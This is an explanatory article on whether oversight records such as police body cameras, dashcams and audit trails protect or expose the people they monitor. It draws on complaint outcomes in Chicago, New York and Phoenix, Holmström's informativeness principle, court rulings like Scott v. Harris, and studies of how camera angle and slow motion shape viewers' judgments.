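# When oversight records protect those they monitor: body cameras, flight recorders, audit trails and AI logs

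## How can a record made for oversight protect the person it watches?

An oversight record is a recording, log or document made so that others can later check how a person or system behaved. Examples include footage from police body cameras, data from flight recorders in aircraft and event data recorders in cars, and audit trails, which are time-stamped lists of who did what in a computer system. Governments and employers introduced these tools largely to hold people to account, but the records often clear the people they cover. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) also keep logs and publish documentation, which might similarly protect them in a lawsuit.

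A traffic stop in Texas in May 2018 is a simple example. A state trooper in Ellis County arrested a woman for drunk driving early on a Sunday. Her lawyer accused the trooper of offering to let her go in exchange for sex and of assaulting her when she refused. Late that Tuesday, the trooper's employer, the Texas Department of Public Safety, released nearly two hours of body-camera video. CBS News, in *After Trooper Falsely Accused Of Rape* (2018), reported that the video showed no assault and no improper remark; AP (2018) wrote more cautiously that it "appears to contradict her claims". The lawyer apologised the next day and said the trooper "should be cleared of any wrongdoing". Meanwhile, a trooper with the same name in another county had received death threats.

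The trooper in this case was the overseen, meaning the person, firm or system whose conduct the record captures. The Department was the record holder, since it stored the video and controlled who could see it. Sometimes one party is both, as when a company keeps logs of its own software. Who holds the record matters because a recording cannot clear anyone while it stays in storage. Texas released its video within three days, but *How Police Have Undermined the Promise of Body Cameras* (Umansky and Farooq, 2023) reports that US police departments routinely refuse to release footage, even when officers kill someone.

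### The four findings in a complaint file

Investigators of complaints against police officers usually choose among four findings. The City of Boston (2026) uses the traditional names and decides cases on a preponderance of the evidence, which it equates to a 51% likelihood that the alleged conduct occurred. Names vary by city, and the City of New York's *Investigation Results* page uses "Within NYPD Guidelines" for what Boston calls "exonerated". Guidance from the City of New York explains the categories with the example of a man who complains that an officer frisked him.

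| Finding | Meaning | The frisk complaint | New York's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained | The alleged misconduct happened and was improper | The officer frisked the man without legal grounds | Substantiated |
| Not sustained | The evidence is too thin to decide either way | Investigators cannot tell whether misconduct occurred | Unable to Determine |
| Exonerated | The event happened but broke no rule | The officer reasonably suspected that the man was armed and dangerous | Within NYPD Guidelines |
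| Unfounded | The alleged event did not happen | There was no frisk | Unfounded |

Officers count as cleared if the finding is "exonerated" or "unfounded", but not if it is "not sustained", even though they may also go unpunished in that case. Much of the disagreement over whether cameras help or hurt the police is about what happens to officers whose cases are left undecided in this way.

### Four ways a record can protect

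A record can deter false claims, settle disputed facts, improve the conduct of those it covers, or prove that they followed a procedure. *The Impact of Video Evidence on Modern Policing* (2003), an early study of cameras in police cars by the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP), has examples of all four. The IACP collected 3,680 survey responses from officers in US state police and highway patrol agencies and visited 21 of the agencies. The findings call for some caution because the IACP did the work for the Justice Department office that had spent $21 million on the cameras, and most of the evidence is what officers and supervisors remembered.

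Supervisors said in interviews that, in at least half of instances, complainants withdrew once they learned that a camera had recorded the encounter. Some of these people had presumably invented or misremembered something. Others may have had a fair grievance but decided that they could not win, and we cannot tell how many from the withdrawals alone. Supervisors typically watched the video, contacted the complainant and settled the matter informally, and they rarely documented a case that ended in the officer's favour. Official complaint statistics will therefore miss much of this deterrent effect.

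A record can protect an officer by settling disputed facts. The IACP describes a crash at a busy intersection between another car and an officer driving to an emergency. At least five independent witnesses said the officer had run a red light. The officer's car had no camera, but a second police car was following with its camera on, and the video showed that the officer had entered on green and the other driver had run the red. A court dismissed a multi-million-dollar lawsuit against the agency, which later recovered its costs.

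Of the 2,244 officers who answered a question about complaints in which video was available, 93% reported that they were exonerated and 5% that the complaint was sustained. The 93% figure is weak evidence of how often video clears officers. The published results have no category for "not sustained", so officers may have reported undecided cases as exonerations, and there is no matching percentage for complaints without video. Some of the sustained cases concerned misconduct that nobody had complained about but that reviewers noticed on the tape, sometimes only improper dress.

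The evidence on conduct is even weaker. An overwhelming majority of the officers interviewed said they reviewed their own footage to critique their work, for instance to see whether they had turned their back on a dangerous person. Nearly half of those surveyed thought the public became less aggressive on learning of the camera. But 70% said the camera had very little or no effect on how they dealt with situations, and 89% said it had no effect on their decisions to use force. Officers may be poor judges of their own behaviour.

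A record can also give a narrower kind of protection by showing that the person it watches followed procedure. During the drug enforcement campaigns of the 1990s, jurors found it hard to believe that a driver carrying large quantities of narcotics would agree to a search of the car. Prosecutors won convictions by showing them video of the driver agreeing. The video protected the officer by showing that he or she had asked before searching, and a log entry can likewise help a professional show that a required check took place.

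How much such proof helps in court depends on the rule of liability. Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care, which the St. Lucie Clerk's glossary entry *Negligence* measures by what a reasonable person would do in the same circumstances. A record of careful work is therefore a direct defence. Under strict liability, a party pays for harm whether or not it took care, so the same record helps only on other points, such as what caused the harm. Under either rule, the monitored party may not be able to keep a bad record private, because each side must hand over relevant records during discovery, a stage of the lawsuit. Lawyers for the agencies in the IACP study strongly supported the cameras, but had occasionally decided to settle after watching a video.

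### Why the default outcome matters

Whether a record helps the people it monitors as a group depends heavily on what happens to them when the evidence cannot settle a dispute. In an invented example, an authority receives 100 complaints, of which 30 are justified. Without a record, investigators prove 10 of the justified complaints and disprove 20 of the unjustified ones. The other 70 stay unresolved, including 20 justified and 50 unjustified complaints. If a record lets investigators correctly resolve 80% of each kind, they prove 16 more complaints and disprove 40 more.

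| | Without a record | With a record |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 10 | 26 |
| Disproved | 20 | 60 |
| Unresolved | 70 | 14 |
| Penalties if the authority drops unresolved cases | 10 | 26 |
| Penalties if the authority pays out unresolved cases | 80 | 40 |

With the record, 60 of the 100 accused are cleared in both settings. But penalties rise from 10 to 26 where the authority drops unresolved cases, and fall from 80 to 40 where it pays them out. Someone who counted only exonerations would miss the increase and conclude that the record protects the accused in both settings.

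An authority that knew the truth would impose 30 penalties. Dropping all the unresolved complaints leaves the total too low and upholding them all leaves it too high, but in both cases the record brings the total closer to 30. If the authority upholds a share *p* of unresolved complaints, the people it oversees face 10 + 70*p* penalties without the record and 26 + 14*p* with it. These totals are equal when *p* is 2/7, or about 29%, which is also the share of unresolved complaints that were justified. If the authority upholds a larger share than that, the record reduces the number of penalties they face.

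Individuals can fare differently from the group. In the first setting, all 16 people whom the record newly exposes did something wrong. The 40 whom it newly clears would have escaped a penalty anyway, but they now have a finding in their favour instead of an open question. That can matter a lot to someone like the Texas trooper, whose accuser's story had spread across the country before any investigator could rule on it.

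Police discipline is close to the first setting. In Chicago, for example, officers receive no discipline after a "not sustained" finding, as Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues (2021) note in *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct*. Civil lawsuits are harder to classify. The claimant normally has to prove the case, which favours dropping unproved claims, but a defendant who faces high legal costs or hostile witnesses may pay to settle one anyway. The agency in the intersection crash had five witnesses against it and might well have settled. Cameras can therefore hurt a police force in disciplinary cases and help it in accident claims.

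The example assumes that conduct stays the same, but better conduct is the one change that could leave the people being watched with fewer penalties even where the authority drops unresolved cases. The improvement would have to be large. With the record in place and the same proportion of justified complaints proved, those complaints would have to fall from 30 to 11 before penalties dropped below the original 10. The example also holds the number of complaints fixed, so it ignores false claims that the record deters. Each deterred claim avoids a possible payment in the second setting, but only an investigation in the first.

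It also assumes that the record is accurate and that investigators can get it. The people being monitored may instead hold the record and release it only when it helps them. If unresolved cases lapse, 60 people are still cleared but penalties stay at 10, so those being monitored benefit from the good records without being penalized for the bad ones. Withholding the bad records gains them nothing if unresolved cases lead to payment, since they pay for those cases anyway. Where cases lapse, legal rules on missing records can reduce the advantage of withholding them by letting a court assume that whatever a party lost or withheld would have counted against it.

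### The economics of a better signal

Economic theory offers a more general reason why someone might welcome being watched. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) studied an employer who cannot see a worker's effort, only a result that depends partly on effort and partly on luck. A flat wage gives the worker no reason to make an effort. Tying pay to the result gives the worker a reason, but it also means the worker can lose pay through bad luck, and a worker who dislikes risk will want compensation for that.

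Holmström asked when some further piece of information, such as a supervisor's report, would allow a better contract. His answer, now known as the informativeness principle, is that it does so whenever it reveals something about the worker's effort that the result does not already reveal. In his notation, *x* is the result, *y* the extra signal and *a* the effort. The signal is worthless if the joint probability density of *x* and *y* splits into two factors:

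f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

Effort appears only in the factor that contains *x* alone, so once the result *x* is known, the signal *y* adds no information about effort. In every other case, some contract using *y* makes both employer and worker strictly better off, even if *y* is very noisy. Steven Shavell independently published the same finding in the same year, according to the Nobel Prize (2016) committee.

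One of Holmström's examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine can fail because of a part he maintains or a part outside his control. If nobody can tell which part broke, he shares the blame in both cases. If he and his employer can tell, the best contract pays him more for the same running time when the other part failed, and the employer can get the same effort at a lower cost. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* makes the general point that workers need a smaller risk premium to accept a job when there is less uncertainty about what they did.

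Some data adds no information about a person's conduct. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes a householder who can make a break-in less likely but cannot affect how much a burglar takes. Once a break-in has happened, the size of the loss adds no evidence about the householder's precautions. The best insurance policy therefore has a fixed deductible and covers everything above it.

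The principle has conditions that real oversight records often fail to meet. It assumes the signal is free, but cameras, storage and review cost money. It may fail where the parties can use only simple contracts. Both sides must also be able to observe the signal, which rules out footage that only the employer can watch. The proof assumes that the worker has a single best choice of effort, which Holmström concedes is hard to verify in general. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* revisits the mathematical method behind the proof.

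In the worked example, officers who had benefited from a lenient default lose that benefit and receive nothing in return. Holmström's theorem implies that, under his conditions, better information creates enough gain to make both sides better off if they rewrite the terms, perhaps with higher pay or firmer protection against unproved complaints. It does not ensure that an employer who installs cameras will offer such terms.

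## Do body cameras clear more officers than they condemn?

In Chicago and New York, investigators cleared more officers than they faulted in complaints with body cameras, by about three to two. Without cameras, the ratio was at least two to one. Footage lets investigators decide many complaints that would otherwise end undecided, and about half of those go against the officer.

That answer is about how complaints end, while many claims about body cameras are about how many complaints people make. The two are easy to confuse, but a camera programme can reduce complaints and still leave more officers facing discipline.

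### How many complaints people make

The best-known trial took place in Rialto, California, over 12 months from February 2012. *Evaluating the Impact of Officer Worn Body Cameras* (Katz, Choate and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers randomly assigned the shifts of 54 frontline officers, 489 with cameras and 499 without. The department received 28 complaints in the year before the trial and 3 during it, a fall of 89%. Officers had slightly more contacts with the public than in the previous year, so fewer contacts do not explain the drop.

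However, the 89% figure compares the whole department with itself a year earlier, so it doesn't use the random assignment. Three complaints are too few to compare shifts with and without cameras. The random assignment was more useful for studying force. Shifts without cameras had about twice as many use-of-force incidents.

Barak Ariel, the Cambridge criminologist who led the Rialto study, also led a larger trial at seven sites. Complaints fell by 93% from the year before, with no significant difference between shifts with cameras and shifts without them. Ariel's team suggested that officers carried their habits over from recorded shifts to unrecorded ones. A new complaints procedure or a general drive for better conduct could also have produced this pattern.

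In Washington, DC, researchers randomly assigned 2,224 officers to wear a camera or go without. Cameras made no statistically significant difference to complaints or the use of force, according to Çubukçu and colleagues' summary of earlier research. Officers did not alternate between shifts with and without cameras, so they could not carry habits from one to the other. But an officer without a camera could still attend an incident with a colleague who had one, which would shrink the measured difference.

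Most other results lie somewhere between Washington's and Rialto's. Complaints fell by 25% in a Las Vegas trial and by 21.1% in a New York one, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Body-Worn Cameras* (2021). The broadest evidence comes from a systematic review of 30 evaluations by Cynthia Lum and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration, a social policy research network. Complaints fell by an average of 16.6% across the 22 studies that measured them. That average is a better guide to what a typical police force can expect than Rialto's results.

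It is less clear how long the reductions last. Rialto's persisted for at least three years, but an earlier review of 70 studies, also by Lum and colleagues, concluded that such reductions often fade. In New York, complaints have since risen well above their earlier level, even though the police began issuing cameras widely in 2019. The city's Civilian Complaint Review Board, or CCRB (2025), received 5,663 in 2024, the most since 2012. Part of the increase may reflect the board's wider remit, since recently added types of misconduct made up 15% of the allegations it fully investigated that year.

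### Why fewer complaints need not mean better policing

A fall in complaints might mean that officers are treating people better or that people are making fewer false claims. Ariel credited both, telling Security Magazine that officers change their behaviour while "disingenuous complaints from the public fall by the wayside". But people with a real grievance may also keep quiet. The Council on Criminal Justice points out that some may fear the footage will be used against them or will make their own behaviour look bad.

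The total number of complaints doesn't show how much each of these explanations contributed, but a fall this large probably had more than one cause. If better conduct alone removed 25 of Rialto's 28 complaints, at least 25 must have been about something officers could have done better, and if deterring false claims alone removed them, at least 25 must have been false. Neither seems likely. Politeness may also have mattered, because a brusque officer can provoke a complaint without breaking any rule.

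Other measures of conduct give only modest support to the idea that officers behave better. In the Campbell review, officers' use of force fell by an average of 6.8%, which was not statistically significant. However, officers might become more courteous without using force less often. In the New York trial, officers with cameras reported 38.8% more stops than those without. The researchers thought these officers were documenting stops they would previously have left unreported, rather than making more. If so, cameras changed what officers did, but in a way that complaint figures would not capture.

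Some evidence also suggests that complainants change their minds. As the previous section described, supervisors told the IACP that at least half of complainants withdrew when they learned of a recording. In Phoenix, Katz and colleagues asked officers how many complaints people had decided not to pursue in the past 30 days because of a camera. They described the result as a 300% increase, but the average among camera officers after the cameras arrived was only 0.03, or four or five complaints across 147 survey responses.

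The share of complaints that investigators sustain does not reliably show why complaints fell. That share should rise if only false complaints disappear and fall if misconduct declines, but footage also gives investigators more evidence, which can raise the share even when the mix of complaints stays the same.

### Where the 93% figure comes from

The most quoted statistic on how complaints end is that video exonerates officers 93% of the time. Police1, a news site for police officers, called it "a whopping 93%" in an article on dashboard cameras. The figure comes from the IACP study of cameras in state police cars, which was completed before body cameras were in general use.

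The 93% figure comes from officers' own survey answers, not from complaint files. Agencies gave the anonymous survey to a random selection of their line officers, and about 61% of those who returned it answered this question. The IACP describes the 93% as a share of cases, but labels it in a chart as a percentage of respondents. If the chart is right, an officer who had faced five complaints counted the same as an officer who had faced one.

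Even an accurate 93% would not show what the cameras contributed, because investigators rarely find against officers anyway. Çubukçu and colleagues cite 111,698 civilian complaints against Chicago officers between January 2000 and June 2015, before the city's districts adopted body cameras. Investigators sustained 2.1% of them. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since many Chicago complaints never reached a full investigation. But because the sustained rate was already low without cameras, a low rate with them is weak evidence that the video made a difference.

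Some small body-camera trials produced equally one-sided results. In two Scottish areas, officers wearing cameras had more than 5,000 contacts with the public and received seven complaints. According to Katz and colleagues, an initial review of the video was enough to dismiss three, and the footage supported the officers in the other four. Seven complaints are too few to estimate a rate, and nobody knows how these complaints would have ended without the video.

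### How complaints ended in Chicago

The Chicago study by Çubukçu and colleagues is stronger because it uses official findings and has a comparison group. The city's 22 police districts received cameras at different times between June 2016 and December 2017. The researchers examined 2,117 complaints from 2013 to 2020 that ended in one of the four standard findings. They excluded complaints about domestic violence and treatment in custody, where body cameras would make little difference.

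| Finding | Before cameras | With cameras | Change in raw share (points) | Regression estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained | 15.4% | 33.0% | +17.6 | +9.9 |
| Not sustained | 48.6% | 16.8% | −31.8 | −5.5 |
| Exonerated | 2.8% | 24.7% | +21.9 | −2.8 |
| Unfounded | 33.2% | 25.5% | −7.7 | −1.6 |

In the raw figures, the share of complaints in which investigators cleared the officer ("exonerated" or "unfounded") rose from 36% to 50%, but the sustained share rose by slightly more. The ratio of cleared to sustained complaints fell from 2.3 to 1.5.

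The regression estimates are quite different because they measure something narrower. The raw shares compare all complaints made before a district had cameras with all those made afterwards, so they also reflect anything else that changed in Chicago over those years, such as a new agency, the Civilian Office of Police Accountability, taking over investigations. The regression compares districts that had just received cameras with districts still waiting for them, and removes changes common to the whole city. It also adjusts for officer and complainant characteristics such as age, race and gender.

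The raw share of exonerations rose by 22 points, but the regression shows a small and statistically insignificant fall. Exonerations probably rose across the city at about the same time, whether or not a district had cameras, perhaps because the new agency used the category more readily than the old one did.

From December 2017 every district had cameras, so the regression no longer had a district without them for comparison. If investigators took time to learn how to use footage, the regression could count part of the cameras' effect as a citywide trend and remove it. The results suggest such a delay: the researchers found no effect on sustained findings in the first three months after cameras arrived, then increases of 15 to 21 points in each of the next three quarters. They also knew whether a district had cameras when someone complained, but not whether a camera had recorded the incident,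 which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

The estimates are also imprecise. The 9.9-point increase in sustained findings is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level, and its margin of error runs from roughly zero to 20 points. For unfounded complaints, the data are compatible with anything from a 14-point fall to an 11-point rise. The study therefore detected no effect on clearances, but a large one is still possible. Taken at face value, the regression estimates imply about 1.2 cleared complaints for every sustained one, so clearances would still outnumber sustained findings, but by less than the raw shares suggest.

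The raw results also vary with the complainant's race. Each cleared share below is 100% minus the shares for the other two findings.

| Complainant | Sustained, before → with cameras | Not sustained, before → with cameras | Cleared, before → with cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 21% → 45% | 38% → 16% | 41% → 39% |
| Black | 10% → 31% | 53% → 18% | 37% → 51% |
| Hispanic | 14% → 27% | 50% → 15% | 36% → 58% |

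Before cameras, investigators left about half of complaints from Black and Hispanic people undecided, against 38% of those from White people. With cameras, that gap almost disappeared. Çubukçu and colleagues conclude that investigators had taken Black complainants less seriously and that footage made the process fairer. But clearances also rose sharply for complaints from Black and Hispanic people and not for those from White people, so officers accused by Hispanic residents gained more than officers accused by White residents. This comparison is based on few cases, with only about 38 complaints from White people in the period with cameras. In the regression, the effect on sustained findings did not differ significantly by race.

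### New York and Phoenix

New York's figures closely resemble Chicago's raw shares. The CCRB (2020) compared 318 fully investigated complaints with body-camera footage, closed by June 2019, with complaints that had no video of any kind. It sustained 31% of complaints with footage and 13% of those without, and exonerated the officer in 30% and 20%, respectively. Subtracting these from all the complaints it decided on the merits leaves about 15% and 6% as unfounded, so the cleared share was 45% with footage and 26% without. The ratio of cleared to sustained complaints was about 1.5 with footage and 2.0 without. The board could not decide 23% of complaints with footage and 51% of those without.

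These comparisons do not adjust for differences between the two groups of complaints. Footage may be more common in some kinds of incident, and the type of allegation clearly matters. The CCRB sustained 56% of allegations of discourtesy when it had footage and 19% when it did not. Unlike security cameras, which often record no sound, body cameras can capture exactly what an officer said.

The imbalance has lasted as cameras have become routine. In the ten years before body cameras, the board closed 52% of fully investigated complaints as "unable to determine". By 2024 this had fallen to 22%, a record low, the CCRB reports. The share of officers it could not identify also fell, from 21% to 12%. An officer whom investigators cannot name is unlikely to be disciplined, so footage also exposes officers who would otherwise have escaped notice.

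The figures in the body of the Phoenix evaluation do not support its summary, which appears to contradict these results. The department gave cameras to officers in one of two patrol areas in the Maryvale precinct and used the other for comparison. In the summary, Katz and colleagues write that officers with cameras were significantly less likely to have a complaint sustained than comparison officers, and infer that video tends to support the officer.

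| Complaints in which investigators found against the officer | 15 months before cameras | 15 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Area with cameras | 22 of 40 (55%) | 8 of 31 (26%) |
| Comparison area | 27 of 66 (41%) | 13 of 73 (18%) |

The share fell by 53% in the area with cameras and by 56% in the area without. After the cameras arrived, investigators were still more likely to find against an officer with a camera than against one in the comparison area. The share hardly changed in the rest of the city, so something probably changed across Maryvale, where the two areas had the same commanders. The Phoenix data are better evidence that cameras reduced the number of complaints, which fell by 22.5% in the camera area and rose by 10.6% in the comparison area.

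### Putting the two effects together

Whether officers as a group face more discipline depends on both the number of complaints and the share that investigators sustain. Before cameras, Chicago's investigators sustained 15 of every 100 complaints. If that share rises to 33%, as in the raw figures, complaints would have to fall by 53% to keep the number sustained from increasing. With the smaller rise in the regression, they would have to fall by 39%.

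The average reduction in the Campbell review is well below either threshold. A city with 83 complaints instead of 100 would sustain between 21 and 28, compared with 15 before. If complaints fell as steeply as in Rialto, it would sustain only three or four. Disagreements about whether cameras protect the police may therefore depend on which trial people have in mind. The calculation combines figures from different cities, and the Chicago rates might not apply to a force where complaints had nearly disappeared.

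### Recordings that are missing or incomplete

All of these results depend on officers switching their cameras on and on investigators receiving the footage. In Phoenix, officers recorded only 13% to 42% of incidents, depending on the month. In Mesa, Arizona, camera activations fell by 42% when the department stopped requiring officers to record, according to Katz and colleagues.

The CCRB describes how gaps in the recording can decide a case. In one incident, officers stopped a group of people they suspected of gambling, and an officer told a partner to "turn it off". The partner did so before the alleged frisk, and investigators could not determine whether the officers had legal grounds for it. In another, a camera recorded two officers cursing at a man in a petrol station. One then realised the camera was still running and turned it off. The man said they used force on him while it was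 off.

Some gaps in recordings are unintentional. Two residents complained that officers had entered their apartment without permission, and the officers denied it. The officers had started their cameras at the door, but these models save no sound from the 30 seconds before an officer presses record, so the conversation at the entrance was lost. Investigators could not determine whether the residents had given permission. If they had, the missing audio would have cleared the officers.

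Between May 2017 and June 2019, the board requested footage for 3,961 complaints and received it for 2,033. In 377 of the complaints for which it received footage, the police department had at first told the board, in response to at least one request, that no footage existed, though some was later found. Investigators often discovered these errors only by chance, for instance when an officer mentioned a recording in an interview. The average wait for footage rose from 20 business days in late 2018 to 42 by mid-2019. In November 2019, the department agreed to let the board's investigators search for footage directly.

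Missing footage probably makes cameras look more favourable to officers than they would be if every incident were recorded. Officers have the most reason to stop a recording when they expect it to be damaging, and the complaint may then end undecided. The board has tried to reduce this advantage by reporting failure to record as misconduct in itself if the officer was issued a camera at least 90 days earlier.

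### Prosecutors mostly use footage against citizens

Complaint files cover only a small part of what police do with their recordings. Merola, Lum and colleagues at George Mason University surveyed a random sample of 1,005 state prosecutors' offices for *Body Worn Cameras and the Courts* (2016) and received 321 replies. Among offices in places with body cameras, 92.6% had used the footage to prosecute a private citizen and 8.3% to prosecute a police officer.

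Merola and colleagues caution against reading too much into the gap, because prosecutors charge far more citizens than officers. The percentages are also based on offices rather than cases, so an office that had used footage against one citizen counts the same as one that had done so a thousand times. Almost a fifth of the offices working with footage had done so for a month or less, which left little time for a rare event such as prosecuting an officer. Still, 62.7% of lead prosecutors expected footage to help the prosecution more than the defence, and 58.3% expected it to increase convictions.

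Katz and colleagues followed domestic violence cases in Phoenix and found that 22 of the 252 with video, or about 9%, ended in a guilty plea or verdict. The rate was 2% for the 933 cases without video in the same period, but it had been 6% before the cameras arrived. Much of the gap between cases with and without video therefore comes from a decline in the rate for those without it. Officers may also have been more willing to record incidents that already looked serious. A newer study of one US jurisdiction, announced by the American Society of Criminology (2026), found that footage significantly affected the outcomes of prosecutors' cases, but that the effects depended on the characteristics of the offence.

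In these cases the citizen is on trial, and the footage helps the officer only indirectly, by supporting the officer's account. In civil lawsuits over excessive force, the officer's own conduct is in question. A federal judge can end such a lawsuit before trial if the important facts are not in dispute. The Council on Criminal Justice cites a study of federal excessive-force lawsuits, which found that body-camera footage could help defendants win at that stage, but only when it showed the whole event.

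## Does the footage speak for itself?

A police video can settle what happened and still leave viewers divided over whether the officer acted properly. Their judgments depend partly on where the camera was and how fast the video plays. The police also often decide how much footage exists and who sees it. Even so, US judges sometimes treat a video as clear enough to end a lawsuit without a jury.

### When a judge relies on the video

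In the best-known example, police near Atlanta tried to stop Victor Harris for speeding in March 2001. He drove off, and after a chase of about six minutes Officer Timothy Scott deliberately rammed his car. Harris crashed and became quadriplegic. He sued Scott for excessive force, and an appeals court allowed the case to go to a jury.

In Scott v. Harris (2007), the Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one. When a defendant asks for summary judgment, meaning a ruling without a trial, judges normally accept the claimant's version of any disputed facts. The majority refused because it thought the dashboard video contradicted Harris so plainly that "no reasonable jury could have believed him". It put the video online and was content "to allow the videotape to speak for itself". Justice Stevens dissented because he thought the same tape supported the lower courts (Kahan, Hoffman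 and Braman, 2009, *Whose Eyes are You Going to Believe?*).

*Assessing the Impact of Police Body Camera Evidence on the Litigation* (Zamoff, 2019), the study mentioned at the end of the previous section, measured how often body-camera video helps police at this stage. Zamoff matched 66 federal rulings from 2015 to 2018 in excessive-force cases with body-camera evidence to 66 from the same court districts without it. According to Mary Fan's review of the study in Jotwell, an online journal, judges granted summary judgment in 77.1% of cases with complete video, about 53% of those with no video and 31.8% of those with partial video.

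Zamoff suggests that judges feel comfortable dismissing a claim when they can watch the whole encounter, but notice what is still in dispute when the video is partial. But the cases may differ in other ways. A chaotic struggle is more likely both to block a camera and to leave the facts unclear. A police department with a complete and damaging video has good reason to settle before a judge rules, so the complete videos that reach a ruling are probably more favourable to the police. The figure for partial video comes from only about 20 cases. And a defendant who loses at this stage can still win the lawsuit before a jury.

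A gap in the footage can lead a court to treat officers in the same case differently. LCW's *A court could rely on some of the bodycam footage and audio* describes a case in which a man named Hughes sued four officers over his arrest. The trial court dismissed all his claims because the recordings contradicted him. The appeals court agreed about three of the officers but sent the claim against the fourth, Officer Rodriguez, back for a jury to decide, because Rodriguez's camera had turned off before the handcuffing and no other camera had captured what was in dispute.

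Judges can also reach different results from the same recording. After two Shelby County deputies fatally shot Nancy Lewellyn, the trial court used only still images of the eleven-second event and let her estate's lawsuit proceed, according to Daigle Law Group's *Video, Use of Force, and Qualified Immunity* (2021). The appeals court reversed the decision, giving the video priority over the usual rule favouring the claimant's account, Police1 reports.

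### What 1,350 people saw in the chase

Kahan and colleagues showed the Harris video to about 1,350 Americans to test the Supreme Court's view of it. Participants read a short account of the case, watched the chase and rated their agreement with several statements on a six-point scale. Most sided with the Court, with 74% agreeing that the danger Harris posed justified ramming his car. They were more evenly split on whether police should have chased him at all, and 45% said the chase was not worth the danger to the public.

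On average, White participants rated their agreement that the force was justified at 4.55 out of 6, and Black participants rated theirs at 3.51. Republicans averaged 4.82 and Democrats 4.07. Kahan and colleagues attribute these gaps to people's tendency to see disputed facts in ways that fit their group's values. But all the personal characteristics measured in the study together explained only about 4% to 14% of the variation in answers, so these characteristics poorly predict what any one viewer will see.

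Kahan and colleagues accept that the outcome might be defensible on other grounds, such as the need for consistent rules on police chases, but they object to the Court's claim that only one reading of the video was reasonable. If twelve jurors were drawn at random from a population like this one, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one thought the ramming unjustified, and about an 89% chance that at least one held that view moderately or strongly. That juror and the others might have changed each other's minds, but summary judgment ends the case before a jury can deliberate.

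### Where the camera is

A body camera points away from the officer who wears it, while a dashboard camera often shows the officer's whole body. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this difference affects how viewers judge the officer. In eight experiments with 2,119 people in total, participants watched silent footage of the same events from one viewpoint or the other.

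In one experiment, 250 people watched two police shootings and an officer breaking a car window. Those who saw body-camera footage rated the officers' actions as less intentional than those who saw dashboard footage did (5.10 against 5.61 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations). The two groups differed more in how much punishment they recommended, by 0.76 standard deviations. Across all the experiments, the correlation between camera type and perceived intent was 0.30, a moderate effect. Jones, Crozier and Strange later found a consistent result in *Look there!*.

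The likely reason is that viewers see more intent in a person who is more visible on screen. Turner and colleagues filmed people doing simple things on purpose, such as tipping over a cup. Intent ratings averaged 4.97 when the camera hid the wearer's body and 6.46 when it showed the wearer's arms or feet. The higher rating was about the same as with a dashboard view. Showing viewers the wearer's name and photograph instead did not raise the ratings in this way. In another experiment, asking people to imagine the officer's point of view made no difference.

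Tipping over the cup was plainly deliberate, so the lower rating was less accurate. This suggests that body cameras can make viewers too lenient towards the wearer. Ratings of the real police incidents cannot be checked in this way, because nobody can know exactly what the officers intended. In those cases, the dashboard view may have made viewers too harsh.

In the last experiment, 203 people eligible for jury duty in Illinois said whether they would indict an officer, meaning send the case to trial. The officer had knocked on the window of a car stopped in traffic, and the startled driver accelerated and crashed. Everyone read a police report, and two of the three groups also watched a 70-second video.

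| | Report only | Report and body camera | Report and dashboard camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intent (1 to 7) | 2.10 | 3.09 | 3.63 |
| Would indict for assault | 73.4% | 48.6% | 70.6% |
| Would indict for battery | 75.9% | 52.8% | 69.1% |
| Would indict for aggravated battery | 75.9% | 48.6% | 60.3% |
| Would indict for official misconduct | 78.5% | 65.3% | 79.4% |

People who saw the body-camera video were the least willing to indict, although the differences for official misconduct were not statistically significant. Yet these viewers saw more intent in the officer's actions than people who only read the report. Turner and colleagues had not expected this and suggest that readers may have imagined something different from what the video showed. If so, the footage helped the officer mainly by replacing what people had imagined, and a video that looks worse than the written report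 could hurt the officer.

Phoenix police officers who tested two body camera models worried that night vision would give courts a clearer picture than the officer had at the time, Katz and colleagues report. The department chose the model without night vision.

### Slow motion

FMG Law, the firm that won the Supreme Court case for Scott, warns that even body-camera video may misrepresent an officer's experience if a court slows, pauses or replays the footage, because officers "get one chance to watch events unfold at full speed".

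Four experiments in *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016) support this worry. The 1,610 participants watched surveillance footage of a real murder or replays of violent contact in American football. Those who watched in slow motion judged the action more intentional, partly because they felt the person had more time to act. The effect persisted even when viewers knew how much time had actually passed, according to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*.

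In four more experiments with 2,737 people, showing the video at both speeds reduced the bias but did not remove it, according to the abstract that Bownds (2016) reproduces in *Slow motion increases perceived intent*. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that people who saw both versions of the murder were still just under twice as likely to vote for a first-degree conviction as those who saw it only at normal speed.

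Studies of football referees have had mixed results on whether slow motion affects experts' judgments. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that slow motion led referees to choose more severe penalties for high-impact tackles. *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video* found no significant effect on how elite officials judged intent. Even if the best officials can resist the effect, jurors may not, because they lack the officials' years of practice at such judgments.

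### From the laboratory to the jury room

The experimenters assigned viewers at random, so their results can show that the way a court presents a video may change how people judge it. The results are much less informative about how often a verdict would change. Participants watched short clips and answered alone, without hearing cross-examination or having to persuade anyone. Turner and colleagues simulated 1,000 grand juries by combining individual answers, so the simulated jurors never discussed the case.

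Officers are also rarely charged in real cases. Turner and colleagues note that 41 US officers faced murder or manslaughter charges over on-duty shootings between 2005 and 2011, while police reported about 2,700 justified homicides. In their experiment, about half or more of each group would have indicted the officer on any given charge. The incidents are not comparable, but the gap is a reason to doubt that the experiment's percentages would apply to real grand juries.

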